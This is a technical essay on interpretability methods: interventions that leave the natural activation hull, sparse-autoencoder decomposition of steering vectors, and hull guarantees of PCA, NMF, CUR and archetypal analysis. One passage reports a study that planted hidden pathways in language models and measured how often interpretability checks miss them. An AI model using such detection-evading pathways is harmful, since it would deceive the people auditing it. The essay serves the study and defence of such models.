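They illustrate the pernicious case with a small circuit. Its input is an activation of four numbers, and its three units apply ReLU to

- 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- h₂ − 0.5
- h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations, and those of class B are (0,0,1,0) and (0,0,1,1). The intervention adds the average of A minus the average of B, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class-B activation.

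| Activation | Coordinates | Three units | Score | In the data hull? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 | yes |
| Natural A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| Edited from (0,0,1,0) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| Edited from (0,0,1,1) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 | no |
| Average of the two natural A | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes |

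Both edited activations switch to class A, and both lie outside the hull. One has a negative h₄, which no natural activation has. The other has h₁ + h₂ + h₄ = 1.5, a sum that never exceeds 1 in natural activations. But the two edits cause the switch in different ways. The edit of (0,0,1,0) works through the last unit, which is zero for all four natural activations, while the edit of (0,0,1,1) produces the same unit values as a natural member of class A.

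Grant and colleagues then project the edited activations onto the hull of class A, and the switch to class A disappears. They take this as confirmation that moving away from the natural activations caused the switch, but their results support a weaker conclusion. For both edits, the nearest point in that hull is the average of the two natural class-A activations, which scores zero. So the circuit doesn't assign even this average to class A, and the projection also cancels the edit that used only an ordinary unit.

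The unusual unit can change the edited activation's class in some contexts but not others. Grant and colleagues extend the circuit with a context value and a class C. At a context value of 0.9, the natural class-A activations stay in class A, but the edited activation that uses the unusual unit moves to class C. At 0.5 it would have stayed in class A, so a test only at 0.5 would miss the problem.

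They also have some evidence that departures from natural activations matter in small networks trained on synthetic data. They fitted DAS on some classes and tested it on others. The farther the patched activations had moved from natural ones during fitting, the worse DAS did on the new classes, and this distance accounted for 73 percent of the variance in accuracy.

Distance is less reliable for identifying individual bad cases. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four pretrained language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt. Liu and Chen switched them off to find exactly which successful interventions had depended on them, then tested whether those interventions lay farther from natural activations than the genuine successes did.

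On a task about gendered pronouns, successes that relied on hidden pathways usually lay closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. Distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at separating the two groups, where 0.5 is chance and lower scores mean the pathway successes lay closer. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can change the model's decision through a hidden pathway, whereas a genuine success may need a larger one. When they trained DAS on models whose pathways pushed neurons outside their normal ranges, between 81 and 100 percent of its successes on this task relied mainly on the pathways.

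A check further downstream worked better. Liu and Chen limited each later neuron to the range it has in natural runs with the same output and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This check scored 0.82 to 1.00 for pathways that pushed neurons outside their ranges. On the three larger models, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 for pathways that kept every neuron within its range, where only the combination was unnatural, as at (1,1). Projecting onto nearby natural activations helped on some models and tasks. Liu and Chen did not try a hull test, which would test combinations directly.

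In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions depended strongly on neurons outside their normal range. A version of DAS that had to avoid the main signal showed this dependence more often, in 49 of its 154 successes on subject–verb agreement in the Qwen2.5-7B model. These 49 cases are only candidates, because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model. The low rate for standard interventions is only partly reassuring, because the check can miss cases. When Liu and Chen planted pathways that kept neurons within their normal ranges, it caught at most 2.6 percent of the cases.

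### Decomposing a steering vector with an SAE

A steering vector made by subtracting one average activation from another has as many coordinates as an activation, so an SAE can take it as input, but the resulting code can be wrong about which atoms the vector contains. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) explains why this happens.

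In one experiment, researchers built a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, from 340 pairs of prompts to Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They used a published sparse autoencoder (SAE) to encode both this vector and a vector of zeros. The strongest atom had a weight of 95.04 for the steering vector and 89.06 for the zeros. The next had weights of 36.34 and 35.94, and four of the top five atoms were the same. A reader who interpreted those atoms would mostly be interpreting the SAE's response to a vector of zeros.

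Steering vectors are hard to interpret because the encoder adds a learned constant to each atom's score before setting negative scores to zero. Activations from ordinary prompts are, on average, strongly negative along the top atom's encoder direction, and a constant of 86.20 roughly cancels this. A steering vector is the difference between two average activations that share this negative component, so the subtraction removes it and nothing offsets the constant. Steering vectors are also much shorter than activations, but lengthening them doesn't restore the missing component.

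If every activation were below some value in that direction and the steering vector were above it, this separating inequality would prove that the vector is outside the data hull. Mayne and colleagues' comparisons of distributions and lengths make this plausible but don't prove it. The vector's short length isn't enough by itself, because a hull that surrounds the origin contains vectors shorter than any example.

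Negative weights cause a separate error. Snow minus dog is (1,−1), and an SAE whose atoms are snow and dog can represent only the snow. If the dictionary also has an atom at (0,−1), that atom may be active in the code, although "less dog" is the more natural reading. Mayne and colleagues found both effects. Of the atoms active on either set of prompts, 51.2 percent were more active on the set that the method subtracts. One of these received a weight of zero in the code for the steering vector. Another atom, which points in nearly the opposite direction to it (cosine similarity −0.82) and is rarely active on either set, was active in the code.

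Some researchers keep the dictionary and fit the weights directly, without the encoder. According to Mayne and colleagues, this avoids the problem with the constant but must still allow negative weights. They propose encoding the activations for the two sets of prompts separately and subtracting the codes. The SAE then receives only real activations, and the difference can have negative weights. However, this method introduces two reconstruction errors instead of one, which may matter because Grant and colleagues later found that SAE reconstructions of ordinary activations also depart from the natural distribution.

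A researcher can still trace the original steering vector to examples in a limited way, by listing the prompts used for each average and labelling one list "added" and the other "subtracted".

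## What common decomposition methods guarantee

A decomposition method can guarantee that its reconstructions stay inside the convex hull of the data only if it restricts both its atoms and its codes. Many common methods restrict only one. Non-negative matrix factorization restricts both, but requires only that they be non-negative, regardless of the data, so its reconstructions can still fall outside the hull.

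### Two constraints and the proof that they suffice

We can write each atom as a weighted sum of examples and collect the weights in a matrix W, with one row per atom and one column per example. Then D = WA, and

ZD = Z(WA) = (ZW)A

If the rows of W and Z are convex weights, meaning they are non-negative and sum to one, then so are the rows of ZW, and every reconstruction is a weighted average of examples. The entries of ZW are non-negative because each is a sum of products of non-negative numbers. Each row of ZW sums to one because an atom with weight z adds a total of z to the row, and the atoms' weights sum to one.

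Suppose the first atom is the empty picture, (0,0), and the second is half snow and half dog, (0.5,0.5). A code with weights 0.4 and 0.6 gives (0.3,0.3). Multiplying each atom's mix of examples by its code weight gives 0.4 of the empty picture, 0.3 of snow and 0.3 of the dog, which is the row of ZW for this point. A row can include many examples, since five active atoms that each average twenty examples may involve a hundred.

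Reconstructions are guaranteed to stay inside the convex hull only if both the atoms and the codes are constrained. If an atom lies outside the hull, a code that puts all its weight on that atom reproduces it, so the reconstruction is also outside. If the atoms lie inside the hull but the codes are unconstrained, a reconstruction can still fall outside. For example, the atom (0.5, 0.5) with weight 2 gives (1, 1), which may not be in the hull.

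The names of these methods can be misleading because "convex" may refer to the constraint on the codes or the constraint on the atoms. In the table of methods by Alcacer and colleagues, "convex coding" has convex codes and atoms whose coordinates lie between 0 and 1. Ding, Li and Jordan (2008) point out in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* that such atoms need not be combinations of the data. In their own convex NMF, the atoms are convex combinations of examples, but the codes need not sum to 1.

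*Deep Matrix Factorizations* (De Handschutter, Gillis and Siebert, 2020) describes a similar model in which each code sums to one, so its entries give the proportions of the atoms in a data point. The entries are proportions of examples only if the atoms are averages of examples.

| Method | Atoms | Codes | Where reconstructions lie | Examples one can list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | perpendicular directions, added to the average | any sign | affine hull of the data | signed weights that sum to one |
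| CUR | real examples | any sign | linear span of the chosen examples | signed weights with any total |
| k-means | cluster averages | one atom at weight 1 | data hull | all members of one cluster, in equal shares |
| k-medoids | real examples | one atom at weight 1 | on real examples | one example |
| NMF | no negative coordinates | non-negative | among points with no negative coordinates | none guaranteed |
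| Semi-NMF | free | non-negative | conic hull of the atoms | signed weights with any total |
| Ordinary SAE | free | non-negative, mostly zero | conic hull of the atoms, shifted by a learned constant | none guaranteed |
| Convex coding | coordinates between 0 and 1 | convex | hull of the atoms | none guaranteed |
| Convex NMF | in the data hull | non-negative | conic hull of the data | non-negative weights with any total |
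| Archetypal analysis | in the data hull | convex | data hull | shares that sum to one |

### Signed weights, even on real examples

Principal component analysis reconstructs data using weights on the examples that sum to one, but some weights can be negative. It starts from the average of the data, which has a total weight of one. Each component is a weighted sum of centred examples, so moving along it adds weight to some examples and takes the same amount from others, leaving the total unchanged. The earlier reconstruction of the snow picture, for example, had weights of 1/3, 5/6 and −1/6. Lee and Seung (2001) describe the method as using cancellations between components to generate variability. One component may therefore show material that another removes.

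Using real examples as atoms seems a natural remedy. Drineas, Mahoney and Muthukrishnan (2008), in *Relative-Error CUR Matrix Decompositions*, start from the problem that components are usually linear combinations of rows and columns, which makes them hard to interpret. A CUR decomposition instead approximates the data matrix by

A ≈ CUR

where C contains actual columns of A, R contains actual rows, and U is a small matrix that connects them. The rows of R are the atoms, so each atom is a real example. The codes are the rows of CU.

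*The CUR Factorization*, a set of lecture notes, uses U = C†AR†, where † denotes the pseudo-inverse, a matrix that gives least-squares weights. This formula does not require the weights to be non-negative or to have a fixed total. The notes prove that, with 98 percent probability, the error is at most slightly more than twice that of the best approximation with k components. This limits the distance from the data, but a reconstruction can be close to its example and still be outside the hull.

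To see this in the plane, add a fourth picture at (0.5,0.25), with some snow and a little dog. It lies inside the triangle, so the hull doesn't change. If CUR keeps both columns but only this one row, it reconstructs the snow picture as the best multiple of the fourth picture:

1.6 × (0.5, 0.25) = (0.8, 0.4)

These coordinates sum to 1.2, so the reconstruction is outside the triangle even though the only atom is a real picture. Keeping the snow picture as a second row makes every reconstruction exact, but the dog picture then becomes

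(0,1) = 4 × (0.5, 0.25) − 2 × (1,0)

When the atoms are real examples, a reader can inspect each one, but the coefficients are shares only if the code is also convex, meaning that they are nonnegative and sum to one. Without that constraint, the description of a real image can include a snow picture with a coefficient of minus two. Archetypoid analysis, a variant of archetypal analysis, meets both constraints by using real examples as atoms and convex codes.

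### One atom at a time

The clustering methods k-means and k-medoids meet the constraints in the simplest way. K-means sorts examples into clusters and replaces each example with its cluster's average. Ding and colleagues write this as a factorisation in which the atoms are the cluster averages and each code has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Every reconstruction is in the data hull, and its list contains every member of the cluster with equal weight. With 2,000 clusters for the 250 million DINOv2 patches, an average list would have 125,000 entries. In k-medoids, each atom is an actual example, so the list has one entry.

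K-means and k-medoids lose accuracy because their codes can't mix atoms. With two clusters for the original three pictures, the best k-means solution averages the empty picture with one of the others and has a total squared error of 0.5. The error for k-medoids is 1. Using the average of all three pictures plus one principal component reduces the error to 1/3, but places two of the three reconstructions outside the triangle.

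### Non-negative codes with free or non-negative atoms

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) prevents cancellation and guarantees that no reconstruction has a negative coordinate, but it doesn't tie the atoms or the codes to the examples. Chen, Mairal and Harchaoui (2014) note in *Fast and Robust Archetypal Analysis for Representation Learning* that archetypal analysis also produces two non-negative matrices when the data are non-negative, and that the difference between the two methods is the convexity constraints.

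NMF also needs data without negative values, but many activations have them. Adding a constant to every value would remove the negatives, but it would also move the data relative to zero, and non-negative sums depend on where zero lies. When Ding and colleagues tried this on the Wave data set, clustering accuracy fell from 0.590 to 0.503 for semi-NMF and from 0.574 to 0.530 for convex NMF.

Semi-NMF avoids the problem by keeping the codes non-negative and leaving the atoms free. For fixed codes, its best atoms are

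D = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀA

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. In k-means no example belongs to two clusters, so ZᵀZ is diagonal and the formula gives the cluster averages. When codes overlap, the inverse can have negative entries, and an atom may then contain negative amounts of some examples.

Ding and colleagues illustrate the difference with seven five-dimensional examples that form two clusters. They scale the atoms and the k-means averages to length one, then compare them. The convex NMF atoms differ from the averages by 0.08 in total, and the semi-NMF atoms by 0.53.

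In their published numbers, the first semi-NMF atom, (0.05, 0.40, 0.70, 0.30, −0.51), lies outside even the conic hull of the data, so changing its length would not bring it inside. The quantity x₁ + 0.15x₅ is positive for all seven examples, and therefore non-negative for every weighted sum of them with non-negative weights, but it is about −0.03 for this atom.

Like semi-NMF, an ordinary SAE doesn't constrain where its atoms lie. Its sparsity limits how many atoms a reader has to examine for one input.

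### Convex NMF and the cost of keeping atoms in the hull

In convex NMF, every atom comes with a list of examples and their shares. Ding and colleagues' algorithm requires only that W and Z have no negative entries, but the atoms can always be rescaled to lie in the data hull. If an atom's row in W sums to 4, dividing that row by 4 and multiplying the atom's weight in every code by 4 puts the atom in the hull without changing the reconstructions. Requiring atoms to lie in the hull therefore excludes no reconstruction that a non-negative W would allow.

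In the example with seven data points, the error was 0.2794 for both semi-NMF and the singular value decomposition (essentially principal component analysis without centring), and about a tenth larger, 0.3088, for convex NMF. Convex NMF lost more accuracy in the comparison on DINOv2 by Fel and colleagues, where it accounted for 55 percent of the variance, against 67 percent for semi-NMF and about 90 percent for the SAE. But its atoms were much closer to real activations, with a distance score of 0.087 against 0.430 for semi-NMF. That score is one minus the cosine similarity between an atom and the nearest activation, so it depends only on direction and doesn't show whether a reconstruction is too long.

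A list of examples is more useful when it is short. Ding and colleagues argue that convex NMF tends to make both W and the codes sparse. They measured the sparsity of the codes on seven data sets, where 49 to 64 percent of entries were nonzero, compared with 82 to almost 100 percent for semi-NMF. For W they offer theoretical arguments. One is that convex NMF has more parameters than semi-NMF when there are more examples than coordinates, even though convex NMF is a special case of semi-NMF, so some of the parameters must be zero. This doesn't follow, because the extra parameters may mean that many different versions of W produce the same atoms, as one would expect given that a point in the hull can have many correct lists. Even if a short list exists, the algorithm may not return it.

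### What a conic guarantee excludes

Convex NMF guarantees only that reconstructions lie in the conic hull of the data, which doesn't limit their size. For the three pictures, this still excludes points with a negative coordinate, such as (1, −0.5), where the amount of dog is negative.

Even this protection disappears on centred data, because the conic hull is then the whole linear span. To see why, call the centred examples b₁, …, bₙ. They sum to zero, so adding the same amount m to every weight leaves any weighted sum unchanged:

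(μ₁ + m)b₁ + … + (μₙ + m)bₙ
= μ₁b₁ + … + μₙbₙ + m(b₁ + … + bₙ)
= μ₁b₁ + … + μₙbₙ

Centred examples sum to zero, so adding the same constant m to every weight μ doesn't change their linear combination. A large enough m makes all the weights non-negative, so every linear combination of centred examples is also a non-negative combination.

This holds because the origin is now the average of the examples, with a positive weight of 1/n on each. It therefore lies in the relative interior of the hull, so we can move a short distance from it in any direction within the span and stay in the hull. We can then reach any point in the span by multiplying a short vector in the same direction by a large enough weight.

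In the three-picture example, subtracting the average (1/3, 1/3) moves the empty picture to (−1/3, −1/3), the snow picture to (2/3, −1/3) and the point (1,−0.5) to (2/3, −5/6). That point's weights on the empty, snow and dog pictures are 0.5, 1 and −0.5. Adding 0.5 to each gives 1, 1.5 and 0, and indeed

1 × (−1/3, −1/3) + 1.5 × (2/3, −1/3) = (2/3, −5/6)

The new list contains one empty picture and one and a half snow pictures. It describes the same point as before, which still has less dog than a picture with no dog at all. A reader might mistake it for an ordinary snowy scene, because the list has no negative entries and no dog. Adding the centred empty picture subtracts, because its coordinates are now negative.

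The same argument shows that centring weakens the constraint on atoms. After centring, the data hull contains a small multiple of every vector in the span, so it limits an atom's length but not its direction, and a free code can make up for the length. Since semi-NMF's best atoms are linear combinations of the examples, convex NMF on centred data can match any semi-NMF fit exactly. A particular dictionary may still reach only part of the span. For instance, non-negative sums of the centred snow and dog pictures fill only a wedge of the plane. The constraint doesn't ensure such a restriction, so one has to inspect the fitted atoms to check for it.

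Fel and colleagues prove in *Archetypal SAE* that reconstructions from their SAEs with constrained atoms lie in the conic hull of the activations. The proof uses the identity ZD = (ZW)A and leaves the totals in Z unconstrained. Fel and colleagues also standardised the activations coordinate by coordinate, which normally includes subtracting the mean. If it did here, the activations sum to zero, so their conic hull is their whole span and the guarantee excludes nothing within that span. Building the atoms from cluster averages doesn't change this, because those averages, weighted by cluster size, also sum to zero.

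The constrained atoms lay much closer to real activations. On centred data the conic guarantee can't explain this, so the reason would have to be how training places the atoms. Training may also explain why convex NMF fitted DINOv2 worse than semi-NMF. Fel and colleagues penalised large code weights in both methods, and a short atom needs a large weight.

Convex weights must sum to one, so the same nonzero constant m can't be added to each of n weights, because their total would change by nm. Centring the data leaves convex weights unchanged, and Alcacer and colleagues report the same for the weights that archetypal analysis fits.

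Centring makes the code constraint easier to meet because zero then always lies in the data hull. If the atoms also lie in the hull, non-negative weights that sum to at most one are enough to keep the reconstruction there. Any weight short of one goes to zero, which represents the average of the data, an equal mixture of all the examples. For the centred snow picture at weight 0.6, the missing 0.4 is divided equally among the three pictures, so the shares are about 73 percent snow, 13 percent dog and 13 percent empty. Convex NMF on centred data would therefore keep every reconstruction in the data hull if the weights in each code were limited to a total of one.

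## Archetypal analysis: convex weights on both sides

Archetypal analysis requires convex weights for both the atoms and the codes, so each reconstruction is a weighted average of examples. It began as a way to save computer time in studies of ozone in the lower atmosphere. Simulating 24 hours took about 24 hours of computing, so a project could cover only a few days. Cutler and Breiman (1994), in *Archetypal Analysis*, wanted to find a few prototypical days that could represent the rest.

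They tried archetypal analysis on measurements of nine variables on 330 days in the Los Angeles Basin. They described each day as a mixture of three extreme days, or archetypes. One was clearly a hot summer day, with an ozone reading in the 92nd percentile. The other two were harder to interpret. A regression on the three weights accounted for 85 percent of the variation in ozone, but only 37 percent of the variation in visibility.

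Another of their data sets held six head measurements for each of 200 Swiss soldiers. Principal component analysis gave patterns that no head could have, some with a negative distance between two points. An archetypal head can't have a negative distance, because it is an average of real heads. But an archetypal day is also an average, so simulating it would mean simulating a day that never happened.

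### The objective and the algorithm

With A for the data, Z for the codes and W for the atoms' weights on the examples, archetypal analysis minimises the squared error

‖A − ZWA‖²

where every row of Z and W is a list of convex weights. Much of the literature writes this as ‖X − SCX‖², with X for the data, S for the codes and C for the atoms' weights.

For fixed atoms, finding the best codes is a convex problem, and so is finding the best W for fixed codes. The joint problem isn't convex, because Z and W multiply each other. Cutler and Breiman therefore alternate between the two:

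1. Take K examples at random as the starting atoms.
2. For each example, find the convex weights on the atoms that come closest to reproducing it.
3. Pick one atom and hold the codes and the other atoms fixed. For each example that uses this atom, work out where the atom would have to be to reproduce the example exactly. Average these positions, weighting each by the square of the atom's weight in that example's code. Then move the atom to the point of the data hull nearest to this average.
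4. Do the same for the other atoms in turn, then return to step 2. Stop when the error barely falls.

No step can increase the error. Steps 2 and 3 both solve the quadratic programme that tests hull membership, with the atoms as reference points in step 2 and the examples in step 3.

### Two atoms for three pictures

Suppose we fit two atoms to the empty picture at (0,0), the snow picture at (1,0) and the dog picture at (0,1). If the atoms start at the snow and dog pictures, the code for the empty picture puts a weight of 0.5 on each atom. Its reconstruction is therefore (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.50.

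To update the snow atom, we ask where each example would need it to be. The snow picture uses it with weight 1 and needs it at (1,0). The empty picture uses it with weight 0.5 and needs it at (0,−1), to cancel the dog atom. With the squared weights 1 and 0.25, the average is

(1 × (1,0) + 0.25 × (0,−1)) / 1.25 = (0.8, −0.2)

This point has a negative dog coordinate, so the atom moves to the nearest point in the hull, (0.8, 0), and the error falls to 0.45. The same step moves the dog atom to (0, 0.8) and the error falls to 0.40, after which another round changes nothing.

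We can check this result by placing the atoms at (t, 0) and (0, t). The snow and dog pictures then each have a squared error of (1 − t)². The nearest point to the empty picture is (t/2, t/2), with a squared error of t²/2. The total, 2(1 − t)² + t²/2, is smallest at t = 0.8, where it equals 0.08 + 0.32 = 0.40.

The reconstruction of the empty picture is (0.4, 0.4), which is half of each atom. One atom is 0.8 of a snow picture plus 0.2 of the empty picture, and the other is 0.8 of a dog picture plus 0.2 of the empty picture. The reconstruction is therefore 0.4 snow, 0.4 dog and 0.2 empty.

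| Method | Empty becomes | Snow becomes | Dog becomes | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average plus one principal component | (0.33, 0.33) | (0.83, −0.17) | (−0.17, 0.83) | 0.33 |
| Archetypal analysis, two atoms | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.8, 0) | (0, 0.8) | 0.40 |
| Best two real pictures, convex codes | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.50 |
| k-means, two clusters | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.50 |

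Each of the four methods produces reconstructions that lie on a single line. The principal component explains 75 percent of the variance but doesn't keep every reconstruction inside the hull. Keeping them all inside lowers the share to 70 percent, and using only real pictures as atoms lowers it to 62.5 percent.

The empty picture accounts for most of the error. Its shares describe the reconstructed point (0.4, 0.4) exactly, but a reader who took them to describe the picture itself would think it was mostly snow and dog. The guarantee applies to the reconstruction, so the shares describe an example well only if the reconstruction does.

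### Where the atoms lie

Cutler and Breiman prove three results about the best atoms. Let N be the number of examples on the boundary of the data hull.

- With one atom, the best choice is the average of the data.
- With more than one but fewer than N, some best set of atoms lies entirely on the boundary.
- With N atoms, placing one on each boundary example gives zero error.

For the three pictures, the single best atom is (1/3, 1/3), with an error of 4/3. The best two are (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8), and the best three are the pictures themselves. No atom appears in more than one solution, so adding an atom can change what all the others mean. In principal component analysis, by contrast, adding a component leaves the earlier ones unchanged.

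We can prove the second result by taking an atom inside the hull and pushing it directly away from another atom until it reaches the boundary. The hull of the atoms still contains everything it contained before, so no example gets farther from it.

This argument shows that some best set lies on the boundary, but not that every best set does. Bauckhage (2014) overstates the result in *A Note on Archetypal Analysis and the Approximation of Convex Hulls* when he writes that archetypes necessarily lie on the hull's boundary. Suppose we add two pictures on edges of the triangle and fit four atoms. Three atoms at the corners already give zero error, so the fourth can go anywhere in the triangle. But Bauckhage is right that the solution is unique when the number of atoms equals the number of corners. A corner isn't a mixture of other hull points, so zero error requires an atom at each one.

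The examples listed for an atom on the boundary are all extreme in the same respect. Some weighted sum of coordinates reaches its maximum over the data at that atom, so every example with a positive share must reach the same maximum. For example, the atom (0.8, 0) has the lowest possible amount of dog, and so do the two pictures on its list. A k-means average, by contrast, includes everything in its cluster.

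### Rescaling the data

The best weights stay the same when we shift the data, as centring does, rotate them, or multiply them all by the same number. Alcacer and colleagues state this invariance for "an affine transformation and scaling", but it fails for affine transformations that stretch some coordinates more than others.

Suppose we measure snow in units ten times smaller, so that the snow picture is at (10, 0). The best two atoms are then very close to (10, 0) and (0, 0.5), with an error of about 0.50, compared with 20.2 if we kept the old weights. The description of the empty picture changes from 40 percent snow, 40 percent dog and 20 percent empty to about half dog and half empty, with almost no snow.

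Stretching the coordinates never moves a point into or out of the hull, because the same convex weights still reproduce it, but it does change which errors matter most to the fit. Cutler and Breiman stretched the pollution data in this way by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, so the archetypes depend partly on that choice.

### When the solution is unique

In an unconstrained decomposition, an invertible matrix P can remix the atoms while its inverse remixes the codes, leaving their product unchanged. Alcacer and colleagues give two conditions that prevent this. Each atom must have at least one example that appears in its list and no other, and at least one example whose code uses only that atom.

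If an example appears only in atom k's list, its share in each new atom after remixing is its old share times an entry from column k of P. The new shares can't be negative, so neither can those entries. By the same argument, the second condition means the inverse of P has no negative entries either. A matrix and its inverse can both be non-negative only if the matrix just reorders and rescales. Since the weights must sum to one, rescaling is ruled out, and P can only change the order of the atoms.

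The fit in the worked example meets both conditions. The snow picture appears only in the first atom's list, and its code uses only that atom. The same is true of the dog picture and the second atom.

This uniqueness is limited. Solutions with different atoms may still have a similar error. The examples that make up an atom also aren't uniquely determined, because a point in the hull can be a convex combination of more than one set of examples.

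The codes also become ambiguous when there are more than d+1 atoms in d dimensions. If the atoms for an empty picture, snow, a dog and a dog in snow lie at the corners of a square, the centre can be coded as half "empty" and half "dog in snow", or as half "snow" and half "dog". According to Alcacer and colleagues, the choice of code often depends on the optimiser, and consistent codes require an additional rule. Fel and colleagues used 3,840 atoms for DINOv2, whose features have 768 coordinates, so their dictionary is well above the limit of 769.

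van Dijk, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Archetypal Spaces Using Neural Networks*, go further and write that it is not possible to fit four archetypes to a rectangle in the plane. But atoms at its four corners fit it perfectly, and only the codes are ambiguous. Cutler and Breiman fitted four archetypes to two-dimensional data 100 times, with a new random sample of about 1,000 points from an oval cloud each time. The atoms clustered around the ends of the oval's long and short axes.

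### Bad starting points

Chen and colleagues note that the alternating method is only guaranteed to approach a stationary point, where changing the codes alone or the atoms alone can't reduce the error. Such a point can have much higher error than the best solution.

For four pictures at the corners of a rectangle, (0,0), (2,0), (0,1) and (2,1), the algorithm's result depends on the starting atoms. If they are (0,0) and (0,1), each picture on the right uses the atom at its own height. The first update moves the atoms to the midpoints of the long sides, (1,0) and (1,1). The codes then stay the same, so the algorithm stops with an error of 4. If the starting atoms are (0,0) and (2,0), it reaches (0, 0.5) and (2, 0.5), with an error of 1, the lowest possible.

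The bad solution isn't a local minimum, because slightly tilting the line between its two atoms while adjusting the codes would reduce the error. The algorithm doesn't find this improvement because it updates the atoms and codes separately.

The bad start used two pictures that were close together, which Cutler and Breiman warn against. The FurthestSum method from *Archetypal analysis for machine learning and data mining* picks each new starting atom to have the largest total distance from those already chosen. Alcacer and colleagues also recommend several runs from different starts. They compare the atoms as well as the errors, because runs with similar errors can produce quite different atoms.

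### Outliers

Because the atoms tend to lie on the boundary, a single faulty example can attract an atom. Suppose we add a corrupted picture at (10, 0) to the original three. With two atoms, one moves almost exactly onto the corrupted picture and the other to about (0, 0.36). The reconstruction of the snow picture is then about 10 percent corrupted picture, 32 percent dog and 58 percent empty, and includes none of the snow picture itself.

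The guarantee still holds because the corrupted picture is one of the examples, so the hull has grown to include it. A hull constraint therefore can't protect against bad data that defines the hull.

Chen and colleagues reduce the effect by replacing the squared error with a loss that grows only linearly for large distances. Ignoring an example at a distance of 9 then adds about 9 to the loss instead of 81, so fewer ordinary examples are enough to keep the atoms where they are. In the example with four pictures, though, even 9 is more than the loss avoided by keeping the atom near the other three, so the atom would still go to the corrupted one. Cutler and Breiman instead discarded the outermost 5 percent of the distribution before fitting in their simulation.

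### Real examples as atoms

Archetypoid analysis requires each atom to be an actual example, so Cutler and Breiman would have had real days to simulate. Each row of W has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, while the codes remain convex. Reconstructions stay in the data hull, and each one's list of examples has at most K entries. For the three pictures, the archetypoids are the snow and dog pictures, and the reconstruction of the empty picture is half of each.

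The shorter lists have a larger error, 0.50 instead of 0.40, and require a harder search. According to Alcacer and colleagues, the usual algorithm starts from a set of examples and tries replacing each one with each unused example, refitting the codes every time. With 2,000 atoms and 250 million DINOv2 patches, one round would involve about 500 billion replacements. They recommend the method only when averages make no sense for the data or when experts need to inspect real cases.

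Simplex volume maximisation is a faster way to choose real examples. It adds them one at a time so that the shape they span is as large as possible. For two atoms this means the pair farthest apart, which is again snow and dog. The method doesn't minimise the reconstruction error directly, and it is just as likely to pick outliers.

Bauckhage estimates how much accuracy this loses by considering a hull whose q corners are all equally far apart. In units where the squared distance between corners is 2, full archetypal analysis with k atoms can reach an error of q − k, and simplex volume maximisation can reach (q − k)(k + 1)/k. The ratio of the first error to the second is k/(k + 1), which exceeds 90 percent with ten or more atoms. His argument covers real data only through an upper bound on the error, so this ratio isn't guaranteed for any particular data set. For the three pictures, the formula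 gives 67 percent and the actual ratio is 0.40/0.50, or 80 percent.

### Relaxed versions

Sometimes the data contain no pure types. If every chemical sample is a mixture, for example, the pure substances lie outside the hull of the samples, and ordinary archetypal analysis can't recover them.

Alcacer and colleagues describe a relaxed version that lets an atom's weights on the examples sum to anything between 1 − τ and 1 + τ, for a small tolerance τ. Atoms are then no longer guaranteed to lie in the convex hull of the examples, because an atom can be up to 1 + τ times a hull point. The result also depends on the choice of origin again, because the weights no longer have a fixed total.

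The relaxation doesn't help with the original three pictures, because the atoms would fit better with slightly negative coordinates, which non-negative weights on these pictures can't produce. If we first subtract the average and set τ to 0.5, one snow picture plus half an empty picture gives an atom that corresponds to (5/6, −1/6) in the original coordinates. The matching atom for the dog is (−1/6, 5/6). The error falls to 1/3, the same as for principal component analysis, and the reconstructions of the snow and dog pictures are outside the hull again.

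Other relaxed versions limit or penalise an atom's distance from the hull directly, as archetypal SAEs do. A limit on distance is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on where the origin is.

### Kernels and archetypes without an input

The error in archetypal analysis depends on the examples only through their inner products, the entries of AAᵀ. Kernel archetypal analysis replaces these with another measure of similarity between examples. This is equivalent to applying a nonlinear map φ to every example and running the ordinary method on the results.

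The guarantee then holds in the transformed space, where each archetype is a weighted average of mapped examples. Often no original vector maps to that average. Suppose φ maps a number x to the pair (x, x²). The numbers 0 and 2 map to (0,0) and (2,4), whose average is (1,2). No number maps to (1,2), because 1 maps to (1,1). The archetype has valid weights, one half on each example, but we can plot or inspect only the examples themselves.

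Requiring the archetypes to be real examples solves this, because each archetype then has an original. Memory is a separate difficulty, because the table of similarities has one entry for every pair of examples, or about 6 × 10¹⁶ for the DINOv2 patches. Approximations can reduce this.

### Learned transformations

A neural network can learn the transformation itself. AAnet, the method of van Dijk and colleagues, has an encoder that turns each example into weights on K archetypes and a decoder that turns weights back into an example. The encoder outputs K − 1 weights, and the last is one minus their total. Training penalises negative weights and totals above one. Giving the decoder a weight of 1 on one archetype and 0 on the others produces that archetype.

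AAnet's codes are approximately convex, but its archetypes have no weights on examples, and its decoder is nonlinear. Its outputs therefore come with no list of examples and can lie outside the data hull. Van Dijk and colleagues say that the archetypes can also lie outside the data by default. Adding random noise to the weights during training brings the archetypes closer to the data, and the researchers choose enough noise that only about 0.1 percent of the data points fall outside the hull of the archetypes.

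*Deep Archetypal Analysis* (Keller, Samarin and colleagues, 2019) places the archetypes at the fixed corners of a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to more dimensions. It also trains the network so that mixtures of the encoded examples reproduce those corners. This restores a link between archetypes and examples, but the link is approximate and applies only within each training batch, and the decoder still doesn't preserve averages.

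### Experiments on curved data

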